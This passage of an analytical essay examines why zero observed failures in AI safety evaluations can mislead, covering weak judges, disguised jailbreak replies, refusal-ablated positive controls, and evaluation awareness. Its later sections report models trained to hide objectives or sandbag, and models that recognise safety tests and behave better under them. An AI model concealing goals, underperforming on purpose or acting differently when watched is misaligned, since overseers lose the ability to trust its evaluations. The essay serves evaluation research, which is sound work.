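Sometimes the definition of harm is too narrow. If the rule for privacy violations covers only home addresses, the judge will pass a reply that reveals where someone works. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe a false zero with a similar cause, from customer service rather than safety. An automatic check flagged none of 100 conversations with a chatbot that took food orders, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 distinct defects in them.

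The judging model had often flagged such problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125. But its scoring form covered only intent, brand voice and personalization, so it filed 113 of its 114 notes about carts and order confirmations under brand voice. The official result was based only on crashes and a few fixed rules, not on those scores. Anyone who had read the judge's comments as well as the totals would have seen that something was wrong.

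The opening of a reply can also mislead a judge. For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco read a small random sample of Fable 5.1's replies that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and then supplied what the user wanted. One began "I can't help with that", called the request emotional abuse, and then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Some people would call that list ordinary self-help advice, so here too the verdict depends on the definition of harm. *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical requests, has an explicit rule to score such replies by what they disclose, however they begin.

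Other judges lack the skill to recognise the harm. *When No Benchmark Exists* compared judges of several sizes with GPT-5 on the same conversations. Of the failures that GPT-5 rated severe, the smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, rated 44% as minor or absent. The two largest judges run locally did so for about 10%. The reference ratings came from GPT-5, a stronger model, rather than from people, and when GPT-5 judged the severe cases again, it rated 4% of them as minor or absent. Some of the 44% may therefore be GPT-5's mistakes, and the figure excludes any harm that GPT-5 missed.

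Sensitivity also varies with the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit violence. With the same number of prompts, zero observed failures is therefore weaker evidence of safety for financial advice than for violent content.

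Harm is even harder to detect in disguised replies. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven safety judges on replies to Chinese requests that they had rewritten to get past safeguards. The judges caught between 23% and 64% of the harmful replies. They did worst on requests for acrostics, in which the first characters of successive lines spell out the message. No judge caught more than 14% of the harmful replies to these requests. Acrostic requests also drew harmful replies more often than any other disguise, so an evaluator who relied on these judges could have concluded that the most effective attacks didn't work.

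Strong models produced most of the reference labels in that study, and experts checked a sample. Some of the labels are debatable. For example, Yang and colleagues counted as harmful a faithful translation of a sentence praising smoking. Some of the harm they describe as missed therefore reflects disagreement over what counts as harm.

### How many judges have to agree

Franco kept every vote of the five-judge panel, so we can isolate the effect of the counting rule. The rates below cover the same 15,652 persuasion and tree-search attempts on each model.

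| Judges who must call the reply harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 of 5 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 of 5 (the published rule) | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Opus 4.8's rate falls to less than a seventh of its starting value, even though its replies don't change. Gemini 3.8 Flash probably accounts for much of the last drop, because it called only 20% of the replies it reviewed harmful, while the other four judges ranged from 58% to 67%. Opus 4.8 looks worst if the rule requires only one or two votes, but Fable 5.1 does if it requires three or more.

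A strict scoring rule can reduce a small number of failures to zero. Only about 30% of Fable 5's confirmed failures were unanimous. If its three intellectual property failures under tree search were typical and independent, there is about a one-in-three chance that a rule requiring unanimity would have counted none of them.

Lowering the threshold produces more false alarms. One of the judges that Yang and colleagues tested, Qwen3Guard, can label a reply "disputed". Counting disputed replies as harmful raised its sensitivity from 45% to 60%, but also raised the share of safe replies it wrongly flagged from 7% to 15%. This trade-off is often worthwhile in a category with no recorded failures, because an evaluator can rescore the category at the judge's lowest threshold and read every reply it flags. In a category of 400 replies, that might be a few dozen.

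### Judging only the flagged replies again

Franco's panel voted only on replies that the automatic scorer had flagged, so it never saw most replies. It overturned nearly half of the flags in the persuasion attacks on Fable 5, which removed many false alarms. But the panel could not catch a harmful reply that the scorer had failed to flag. In Franco's words, it "filters precision, not recall". Even the 10.39% figure for Opus 4.8 omits any harmful replies the scorer missed.

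Fable 5's zero in privacy under persuasion could mean either that the scorer flagged nothing or that it flagged some replies and the panel rejected them all. The second would be a stronger reason to look again. Evaluators could show which happened by publishing the number of replies flagged in each category.

Studies of judges often have the same gap. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 human labels, but only for replies that one automatic judge had already flagged. Most of the others were plain refusals, and labelling them would have used up the budget. On a balanced set of the flagged replies, four other judges did only slightly better than chance at telling harmful from harmless. These were the hard cases, so the result doesn't mean that judges guess at random on ordinary refusals. It also doesn't show how much harm the first judge missed.

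The same study found that judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong. A bigger panel may therefore make the same mistakes rather than correct them.

### Prompts that got no answer

Fable 5 answered 56.1% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts and Opus 4.8 answered 91.0%, so leaving out the empty replies changes the comparison considerably.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52% | 5.02% |
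| Tree search, answered attempts | 10.13% | 9.74% |
| Persuasion, all attempts | 3.00% | 0.42% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts | 3.07% | 0.69% |

Most of Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 under tree search came from not answering, but most of its advantage under persuasion did not. The adjusted figures are still not a fair comparison, because the two models answered different prompts. If Fable 5 mainly left the most dangerous requests unanswered, the ones it answered were easier to handle safely. Failing on those as often as Opus 4.8 failed on the prompts it answered would then make Fable 5 the less safe model when it does answer.

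Franco doesn't say what caused the silence. Anthropic's documentation page *Refusals and fallback* suggests a likely cause. Safety classifiers screen requests to Fable 5, and when they block one before the model has written anything, the developer receives an empty message marked as a refusal. Opus 4.8 is not on the list of models with these classifiers.

A content filter can stop a model from answering even when it is able to. In *EnigmaForge* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles hidden in stories, a filter blocked Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. On the 14 that got through, the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00.

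Whether a blocked request should count as safe depends on the claim. It is a success if the claim is that the service as sold gives no harmful replies, but missing data if the claim is about the model behind the filter. *BioDisclose* handles this sensibly by counting blocked requests as safe in its main results, reporting how many there were, and repeating the analysis without them.

Even for the service, an empty reply from Fable 5 may not mean that the user gets no answer. Anthropic lets developers pass a blocked request automatically to another model, and its examples use Opus 4.8 as the substitute for Fable 5. A user of a product built this way might get an answer from Opus 4.8 to a request that Fable 5's classifiers had blocked. Zero observed failures for Fable 5 would then be little evidence of how safe the product is.

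Whether to count or remove blocked requests hardly matters when there are only a few. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a safety test for workplace agents, filters stopped three suspicious runs of Gemini 4 and two of Claude Opus 5.5, and removing them changed no model's safety rank. Fable 5 failed to answer far more often. Its persuasion rates imply that it answered about 61% of persuasion attempts. If it answered the same share of the roughly 500 privacy requests, its zero failures there come from about 305 replies, and the upper bound on its failure rate when it answers is 1.0% instead of 0.6%.

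### Correcting the upper bound for missed harm

Suppose a model fails with probability p and the judge catches a share s of the failures. The judge then flags any one reply with probability p × s. The 5.8% bound from 50 clean replies therefore applies to p × s, and the upper bound on the real failure rate is:

p = 5.8% / s

If the judge in the invented benchmark catches 56% of failures, as the smallest judge in *When No Benchmark Exists* did, the upper bound on a single model's failure rate rises from 5.8% to about 10.4%. Rejecting a failure rate of 1% then takes 534 independent clean replies instead of 299. If the judge catches 90% of failures, the bound is 6.5%.

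This assumes that s is known exactly, that it is the same for every failure, and that misses are independent. The 56% figure fits each of these assumptions only loosely. It comes from Norwegian conversations, covers only severe failures, and relies on GPT-5's verdicts being correct. If the judge can't recognise some kind of failure, such as an address given as directions from a landmark, its sensitivity to that kind is zero, and a clean run gives no bound on how often it occurs. False alarms need no correction, because they would only have made a clean run less likely.

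The standard correction for an imperfect judge, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends, doesn't help here. It also uses specificity, the share of harmless replies that the judge marks safe:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

When the observed rate is zero, the estimate is zero if the judge never raises a false alarm and negative if it sometimes does. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a judge's 0% can't bound the true rate without independent human data. They are right that outside data is needed, but the simpler formula above does give a bound once an evaluator has a trustworthy estimate of sensitivity.

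One estimate may not suit all eight models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing a calibration across models assumes the judge makes the same kinds of errors on each. A model that often apologises before complying could break that assumption.

### Reading the replies marked safe

To estimate sensitivity, people have to read a random sample of the replies that the judge marked safe, preferably without seeing its verdicts. Suppose the judge flagged 200 of the invented benchmark's 4,000 replies, all correctly. Reviewers read 380 of the other 3,800 and find ten harmful ones. That suggests about 100 missed failures in total, so the judge caught 200 out of 300, a sensitivity of 67%. The privacy bound for one model would then be 8.7%. Because the reviewers found only ten missed failures, the sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 81%.

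The larger problem is that this figure comes mostly from other categories, and the judge may be worse at privacy. There are only 400 privacy replies, so it is better to read them all, which would take about 13 hours at two minutes each. If the readers find no harm and miss none, the bound for each model returns to 5.8%. In a test with many thousands of replies, readers would have to check a sample instead. By the rule of three, if they found no harm in 100 replies marked safe, the rate among all replies marked safe could still be as high as about 3%.

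Human readers miss things as well. When Zhang and colleagues had two people independently check 80 conversations, one found 15 with defects and the other found 9. In seven of their eight disagreements, one of them had overlooked a real defect.

Published audits can be easy to misread. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts checked 270 replies and found 26 harmful ones that the judge had missed. The paper reports this as a false negative rate of 9.6%, or one violation in ten, but that is a share of all 270 replies, including the safe ones. Its other figures imply that about 195 replies were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of the harmful ones. Of the roughly 91 sampled replies that the judge had marked safe, 29% were harmful.

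Judges can also wrongly flag many safe replies. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept speech, included a blinded check of 500 replies, in which the judge missed three of 186 harmful replies but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones. Because the judge caught 98% of harmful replies, correcting a zero result for missed harm would make a negligible difference.

A judge's good result on one set of replies may not carry over to another. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that a judge called WildGuard missed 2% of the harmful replies in a common test set. It missed 12% when they rewrote the same replies as stories, and all of them when they put harmless text before and after the harmful part. On replies to the disguised Chinese requests that Yang and colleagues used, it missed 77%. An evaluator who took WildGuard's sensitivity from the first test would have corrected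 the 5.8% bound to 5.9%, but the corrected bound for replies like those in the Chinese set is about 25%.

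## How can evaluators check that the test would have caught the harm?

Reading replies by hand can make up for a weak judge, but not for prompts that gave no opportunity for the harm or an attacker too weak to bring it out. Evaluators can check all of these parts together by running the test on a positive control, a model known to have the failure. If the test finds no failures in that model, finding none in another model is very little evidence that the other model lacks the failure.

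### The same problem in drug trials

When a trial finds no difference between a new drug and a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't detect its effect. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. A trial demonstrates this ability only by finding a difference.

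One way to check that a drug trial could have detected a benefit is to give a third group of patients a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new drug doesn't, the new drug is probably ineffective. If neither beats the placebo, the trial doesn't show whether the new drug works. This is a real risk for conditions such as depression and anxiety, where even well-run trials often fail to show a benefit from drugs that do work.

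Side effects are a closer parallel to harm categories. According to the FDA, a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect should usually include another drug that does cause it. In some cases, researchers can instead cite earlier trials of the same design that detected the side effect.

The FDA also describes a problem with incentives. A company trying to show that its drug works has good reason to run a careful trial, because mistakes tend to hide a real effect. But if the company hopes to find no difference, the same mistakes can help it. A developer testing its own model for harm is in a similar position, since weak prompts and a lenient judge both make zero observed failures more likely.

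### Ordinary models and copies that no longer refuse

*When No Benchmark Exists* uses a refusal-ablated model as its positive control. Ablation removes a direction in the model's activations that controls refusal, which should leave the model's abilities intact.

The researchers used three Qwen3.5 models, with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters, and an ablated copy of each. They wrote eight scenarios in Norwegian about safety and legal matters. In each scenario, an auditor model played the user over several turns, and a judge rated the conversation from 0 for the most severe failure to 4 for the safest outcome. The researchers converted the ratings to a score out of 100 and ran all eight scenarios ten times per model.

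The paper requires that the test respond to a known difference in safety, that its scores depend mainly on the model being tested, and that they remain stable when the test is repeated.

For the first requirement, the paper reports the AUROC, which is the probability that a random run of the ordinary model scores higher than a random run of its ablated copy. An AUROC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect separation. Ten runs of each model give 100 pairs. Across three model sizes and the four combinations of auditor and judge that the researchers considered reliable, the AUROC ranged from 0.89 to 1.00. The lowest value has a 95% interval of 0.71 to 1.00, so the test may separate the models noticeably less well with that combination.

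The second requirement also held, but by a smaller margin. Partial eta squared, which compares the variation in scores due to each component with the variation left unexplained, was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Among ordinary models alone, the figures were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.69, and the intervals for the tested model and the auditor overlapped slightly. Because the auditor and the judge also affect scores, an evaluator who changes either one has to run the positive control again.

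The evidence for stability is weaker than it looks. A single run of an ordinary model was typically 8.3 points from the ten-run average, while the average of nine runs was only 0.9 points from it. Leaving out one run of ten always shifts the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, so the 0.9 is simply a ninth of 8.3 and would be the same if the scores varied purely at random. The single-run figure suggests that a ten-run average is typically off by nearly three points. That is accurate enough to tell a model from its ablated copy, but not to rank two models a few points apart.

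A stronger auditor can make it harder to separate an ordinary model from its ablated copy. With the 35-billion-parameter judge, replacing a 35-billion-parameter auditor with a 122-billion-parameter one lowered the AUROC for the smallest model from 0.97 to 0.89. The stronger auditor lowered the ordinary model's scores, bringing them closer to those of the ablated copy, which were already near the bottom.

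### Scores that never moved

The researchers also ran the same scenarios through Petri, an open-source auditing tool from Anthropic. In Petri, an auditor model holds long conversations with the tested model, and a judge scores each conversation on 38 dimensions, such as cooperation with human misuse.

| Result on the Norwegian scenarios | Number of Petri's dimensions |
|---|---|
| Never fired | 13 |
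| Fired in under 5% of conversations | 8 |
| Fired more often, but did not respond clearly to safety or model size | 3 |
| Responded to model size only | 4 |
| Responded to the removal of refusals | 10 |

These counts include conversations with a refusal-ablated copy of the 9-billion-parameter model. The paper does not state this, but its definitions imply that 13 dimensions showed no failures even for a model that no longer refused. An ordinary model's zero on one of those dimensions is no evidence that the model is safe, because the copy got the same result.

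The scenarios may be the cause. Eight scenarios run ten times each give only 80 conversations per model, and a Norwegian legal question gives a model little opportunity for sabotage, for example. Alternatively, the copy may not have the failure, since removing a model's refusals doesn't make it inclined to sabotage anything. In that case, the dimension may work well but need a different positive control. The result therefore doesn't show a general fault in Petri, which Anthropic designed to discover behaviours across many kinds of scenario.

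A successful control for one dimension doesn't validate the others. Petri's general "concerning" score had an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every combination the researchers tried. Its score for unprompted bizarre behaviour flagged some transcripts, but its AUROC for the two larger models was 0.39 and 0.54, no better than chance. Evaluators need a control for each harm category in which they want to interpret a zero.

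In the invented benchmark, an evaluator could run the 50 privacy prompts on an ablated copy of one of the eight models. If the judge records failures on 30 of them, the prompts can elicit the harm and the judge can detect it. If it records none, the evaluator should read the copy's replies. Real addresses would mean that the judge missed the harm, while made-up addresses would suggest that the model can't provide real ones. Harmless answers to harmless questions would mean that the problem was in the prompts.

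### How much a clean result is worth

A positive control also makes it possible to calculate how much evidence a zero provides. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio from fixed benchmarks to any test procedure by using two detection rates. The first, q1, is the probability that the procedure elicits the harm from a model that has the failure. The second, q0, is the probability that it does so from an acceptable model. One trial with no harm provides this much evidence, measured in bits:

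|log₂[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]|

Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result is then (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1) = 1/9 as likely from an unsafe model as from an acceptable one. That is 3.17 bits of evidence, and each bit halves the odds that the model is unsafe. An evaluator who started with even odds should now put the probability that the model is unsafe at 10%. A fixed benchmark on which unsafe models fail 0.1% of prompts and acceptable models fail 0.05% would need roughly 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide the same evidence.

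If the team succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, it is equally likely to find no failures in either kind. The ratio is then 1, and a clean result provides no evidence about which kind was tested. A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a result of zero failures informative.

| q1 | q0 | Evidence from one clean result | Factor by which the odds fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 3.32 bits | 10 |
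| 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.85 bits | 1.8 |
| 10% | 0% | 0.15 bits | 1.1 |

Kaur thinks q0 is the harder rate to estimate, because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If an evaluator can't estimate it, they can use an upper limit, which gives a cautious figure for the evidence. In the table, uncertainty about q0 appears to matter little when q0 is low. With q1 at 90%, raising q0 from 0% to 10% only lowers the factor from 10 to 9, whereas lowering q1 from 90% to 50% removes most of the evidence.

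The rates have to refer to the same unit as the trials. In adaptive testing that unit is the whole campaign, because each attempt depends on the ones before it. Kaur explains that to get a second trial, the evaluator has to start again with a different operator or random seed and carry nothing over. With the rates above, a campaign of 100 failed attempts provides 3.17 bits, but counting each attempt as a trial would incorrectly give 317.

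This means that measuring q1 precisely takes many campaigns. If a red team broke the positive control in nine of ten campaigns, the estimate of q1 would be 90%, but the 95% interval would run from about 55% to nearly 100%. If q1 were 55% and q0 were 10%, a clean campaign would only halve the odds.

Kaur's rates are illustrations rather than measurements of a real procedure. Kaur says AI laboratories routinely build models that could serve as positive controls but almost never report how often their tests detect the failure.

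### Finding a planted behaviour

A few studies have measured detection rates by planting a behaviour in a model and asking investigators to find it. In a 2025 auditing game from Anthropic, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an objective and conceal it. Three of four teams identified the objective.

A handful of human teams can't give a precise detection rate, and they can't repeat the test once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced them with an automated investigator. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each in four ways, and trained the resulting 56 models not to disclose them. The behaviours included flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of inventing citations.

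The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Giving it summaries of Petri conversations lowered the rate to 30.9%. With the best tool, which had another model write many text fragments for the tested model to continue, the rate was 58.0%.

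The averages hide large differences between behaviours. With ordinary chat, the investigator detected excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to mistaken users in only 17. With the Petri summaries, it detected them in 37 and 41 runs respectively. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator relied too much on the summaries and explored less on its own. An evaluator who knew only a tool's average rate could badly misjudge a zero for a particular behaviour.

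The choice of tool can strongly affect whether a test finds a harm. In one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, the investigator found the bias in one of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 15 of 16 when another model wrote opening words that the tested model had to continue. If neither method ever raises a false alarm, a clean run with chat lowers the odds of this bias by a factor of less than 1.1, while a clean run with the other method lowers them by a factor of 16. But Sheshadri and colleagues tested only models with planted behaviours, so they measured q1 more directly than q0.

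These detection rates probably underestimate how often a test for a named harm category would detect it. The investigator was not told which behaviour to look for, and forming the right hypothesis was often the hard part, sometimes even with good evidence. When Sheshadri and colleagues wrote scenarios for each behaviour they had planted, all 56 models showed the behaviour more strongly than the original Llama model. An evaluator testing for a specific harm should therefore detect it more than 35.5% of the time, as long as the harm takes the form the evaluator expects.

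### Finding a hidden ability

Other researchers, including Greenblatt and colleagues in 2024, have planted a hidden ability rather than a harmful habit. They use password-locked models, which do badly on a task unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to confirm that the model has the ability, then check whether an evaluator without the password would find it.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, turned this into a contest between two teams from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests. One of the two, Cedar, imitated the answers of a much weaker model on many tasks. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking challenges, and its password was an indentation of two spaces instead of four in the description of its tools.

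The other team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models without training them, and it judged only one of the five models correctly. It flagged Oak, which was sandbagging, but also all three honest models. It concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy, but Cedar was sandbagging too, so the team's approval was no evidence that a model was honest. The honest models looked suspicious because the first team had given some models odd habits, such as double negatives and sudden switches of language.

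The investigators then had another 80 hours, during which they could train the models. They caught Cedar and cleared one honest model but no longer flagged Oak, so they judged two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models are far too few to estimate detection rates.

Training was nevertheless much better at restoring the hidden ability than the verdicts suggest. Training on a single correct worked example from the task in question brought both sandbagging models back to full performance. However, the investigators ran out of time to try this on Oak's hacking task, and the researchers established the result only afterwards. Examples from other tasks did not work, nor did training the models not to refuse. The same example sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

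### Whether planted failures resemble natural ones

A detection rate measured on a failure that researchers planted may not apply to one that arose naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that planted behaviours are easier to find, because training on one narrow behaviour changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internals. Taylor and colleagues warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms without having been deliberately trained to.

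Planted failures could also be harder to find than ones that arise on their own. The sandbagging models were trained directly to underperform, so they didn't plan it in their written reasoning, where an investigator might have read it. A model that worked out the strategy on its own might write down its plan, though it might also resist attempts to draw out the hidden ability.

*AuditBench* gives some idea of how much detection depends on how a behaviour is planted. The researchers trained models on either documents describing the behaviour or example conversations, and used a milder or a tougher kind of training against confessing. Averaged across the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest, although both groups had the same 14 behaviours. Assuming no false alarms, a clean audit would cut the odds that the behaviour is present by a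 factor of about 2 at the higher rate and 1.3 at the lower. Nobody knows which group is most like a natural failure, so the cautious choice is to measure several kinds of control and use the lowest detection rate.

A test that catches a large planted failure may still miss a small one. FDA's *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026) deals with drugs that lengthen the QT interval, a part of the heart's electrical cycle. A trial must be able to detect a change of about 5 milliseconds, and researchers check this by giving some volunteers a drug known to lengthen the interval. If that drug's effect is much larger than 5 milliseconds, detecting it doesn't prove that the trial would detect a small one. Researchers can then look at the hours when the drug's effect is weaker.

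A refusal-ablated model can be too easy to detect for the same reason. If it gives out an address on most privacy prompts, even a crude test will detect the failure, but an evaluator may worry about a model that does so once in 100 replies or only in an unusual situation. A copy with only some of its refusals removed, or a model trained to fail only in certain contexts, would be a more demanding control.

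Removing refusals also creates a control only for harms that refusals prevent, as *When No Benchmark Exists* acknowledges. It works for requests for a stranger's address or a weapon recipe, but it probably wouldn't make a model flatter its users or discriminate between job applicants. A model that has actually failed in the relevant way would be a better control. For sycophancy, OpenAI could use its withdrawn GPT-4o update, and for covert sabotage, evaluators could use Gemini 3.1 Pro, given its record in the study by Lynch and colleagues. But if no known model has ever failed in a category, evaluators have to plant the failure, even though it is artificial.

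Outsiders can't remove the refusals from a model whose internals they can't access. They have to use an open model as a stand-in, and it may respond differently to the same prompts. Developers have better options because they can train a "helpful-only" model, which complies rather than refuses. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, used a helpful-only version of Claude Sonnet to write the example conversations for *AuditBench*.

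Even a well-matched control can mislead if it reacts to being tested differently from the evaluated model. If the evaluated model recognises the test and behaves better but the control does not, the control's detection rate will overstate the test's chance of catching harm in the evaluated model. Kaur points out that a zero would then be weaker evidence than the formula indicates.

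## Might a model behave better because it is being tested?

One prompt in the invented benchmark asks for the address of "Jane Doe of 123 Main Street". A model might take the placeholder name as a sign of a test and refuse, but give out a real customer's address when in use. The judge would correctly record no failure on the test, but the zero would be a poor guide to how the model handles real customers' addresses.

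Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) credits the term to Needham and colleagues (2025). It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model said so often that it suspected a test that the results would not have been reliable.

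A model can produce a false zero of this kind without planning to deceive anyone. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates incidental dependence on the signs of a test, where exam-like wording happens to produce more careful answers, from strategic dependence, where a model pursues different aims in tests and in use. The paper argues that if signs of a test are always present, no finite set of tests can distinguish a strategic model from a well-behaved one.

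### What a recognised trial is worth

Suppose a model has no failures in 500 independent trials but recognises 80% of them as tests. If all 500 count, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.6%. If its behaviour in the 400 recognised trials does not indicate how it behaves with real users, only the other 100 count, and the bound rises to about 3%. A model that fails on 1% of the requests it does not recognise as tests, and on none of those it does, would pass all 500 trials 37% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time if it recognised none of them.

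Discarding every trial that the model recognised as a test is the most pessimistic choice, because it assumes that awareness makes failure impossible. If awareness instead made failures five times rarer, each recognised trial would count about a fifth as much as an unrecognised one, and the bound would be about 1.7%.

More prompts of the same kind don't solve the problem. Ten times as many would leave 1,000 unrecognised trials and lower the bound to 0.3%, but that bound covers only prompts in which the model misses the signs of a test, and these may be the mildest ones. If the model recognises every prompt as a test, 5,000 trials are no more informative than 500.

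### Three ways to measure awareness

Evaluators can search a model's written reasoning for statements that it suspects a test, ask it directly whether a transcript comes from a test, or look for signs of suspicion in its activations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used the first two methods on GPT-5.2. They also counted "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody will oversee or grade the work. The table compares real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations, and two kinds of alignment test. Scheming tests give a model opportunities to work covertly against its developer, and reward-hacking tests give it opportunities to score well by cheating.

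| GPT-5.2 | Real use | Replays | Scheming tests | Reward-hacking tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called it a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Stated suspicion in its reasoning | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

What we can conclude from zero failures can depend on how we measure whether the model recognises a test. In the 500-trial example, a recognition rate of 26.8% would leave 366 unrecognised trials and a bound of 0.8%, while a rate of 99.99% would leave no trials from which to calculate a bound.

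A direct question probably overestimates how often a model notices that it is being tested, because the question prompts it to look for signs of a test. In this study, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 answered the question after reading the whole transcript, and it relied largely on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A model busy with a task may never consider whether it is being tested. Counting stated suspicion probably gives too low an estimate, because a model can notice a test without writing anything about it.

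Activations could in principle reveal awareness of being tested that doesn't appear in a model's output. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, they told the model in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences in activations between paired prompts to get a direction, then measured how far the activations for other prompts lay along it. In each of six open models, the direction separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

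That score still allows many errors, and the direction may partly track the style of benchmark questions. The internal score also correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with the suspicion models stated in their replies, and at least 93.9% of each model's replies showed no suspicion. An evaluator who finds no suspicion in a model's reasoning therefore can't assume that the model failed to detect the test.

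### How often current models notice

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses internal evidence to score the influence of test awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

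This measure is more useful for interpreting a result of zero failures, because it excludes awareness with no visible connection to the model's actions. But cheema objects that the card gives little or no information about how the behaviour changed. A model that suspects a test could become more careful, or it could take a risk because it thinks nobody will get hurt.

A model can also suspect a test more often in the category with no failures than it does on average. Anthropic reported that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown, working with high autonomy and discovering unethical information.

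Models from other developers are also becoming aware of being tested. The Singapore laboratory Neo Research tested Chinese models on a set of fictional scenarios, originally from Anthropic, that threaten a model's goals or continued operation. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that test awareness in Chinese models had risen from near zero within a few months, while Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly 80%. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60%.

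According to MEXC, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored only 17%, which the researchers attributed to weaker reasoning rather than better alignment. If they are right, a finding of zero failures may be less vulnerable to this problem when the model is less capable, but that advantage will shrink as the model's successors improve.

In early December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when they are in a test and may give the answers evaluators expect. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) lists the company's other checks, including monitoring during training and internal use, and automated agents that search for misbehaviour. Because OpenAI, Anthropic and Neo Research use different tests and measures, readers can't use their rates to rank the three groups of models.

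### Suppressing the signals

A high rate of models recognizing that they are being tested doesn't show that a result of zero observed failures is misleading. To find out, researchers have to change how aware the models are of the test and see whether the number of failures changes too.

The clearest case is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests unexpectedly fell to 0% in 2025. When researchers used a technique called steering to weaken activations linked to recognising a test, the rate rose to roughly 8%. According to the Apollo Research talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the targeted activations included some linked to fake or suspicious content. Hobbhahn (2025) adds in the talk's summary that removing awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding it reduced such behaviour.

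Anthropic repeated the exercise on a later Claude model. According to a system card passage that Ivanov quotes, suppressing one awareness signal moderately increased misaligned behaviour and reduced stated suspicion. Suppressing other awareness signals, or making random changes of the same kind, had much smaller effects. The weaker effect of the random changes suggests that disturbing the model wasn't enough to cause the increase. But the result depended heavily on which signal the researchers suppressed.

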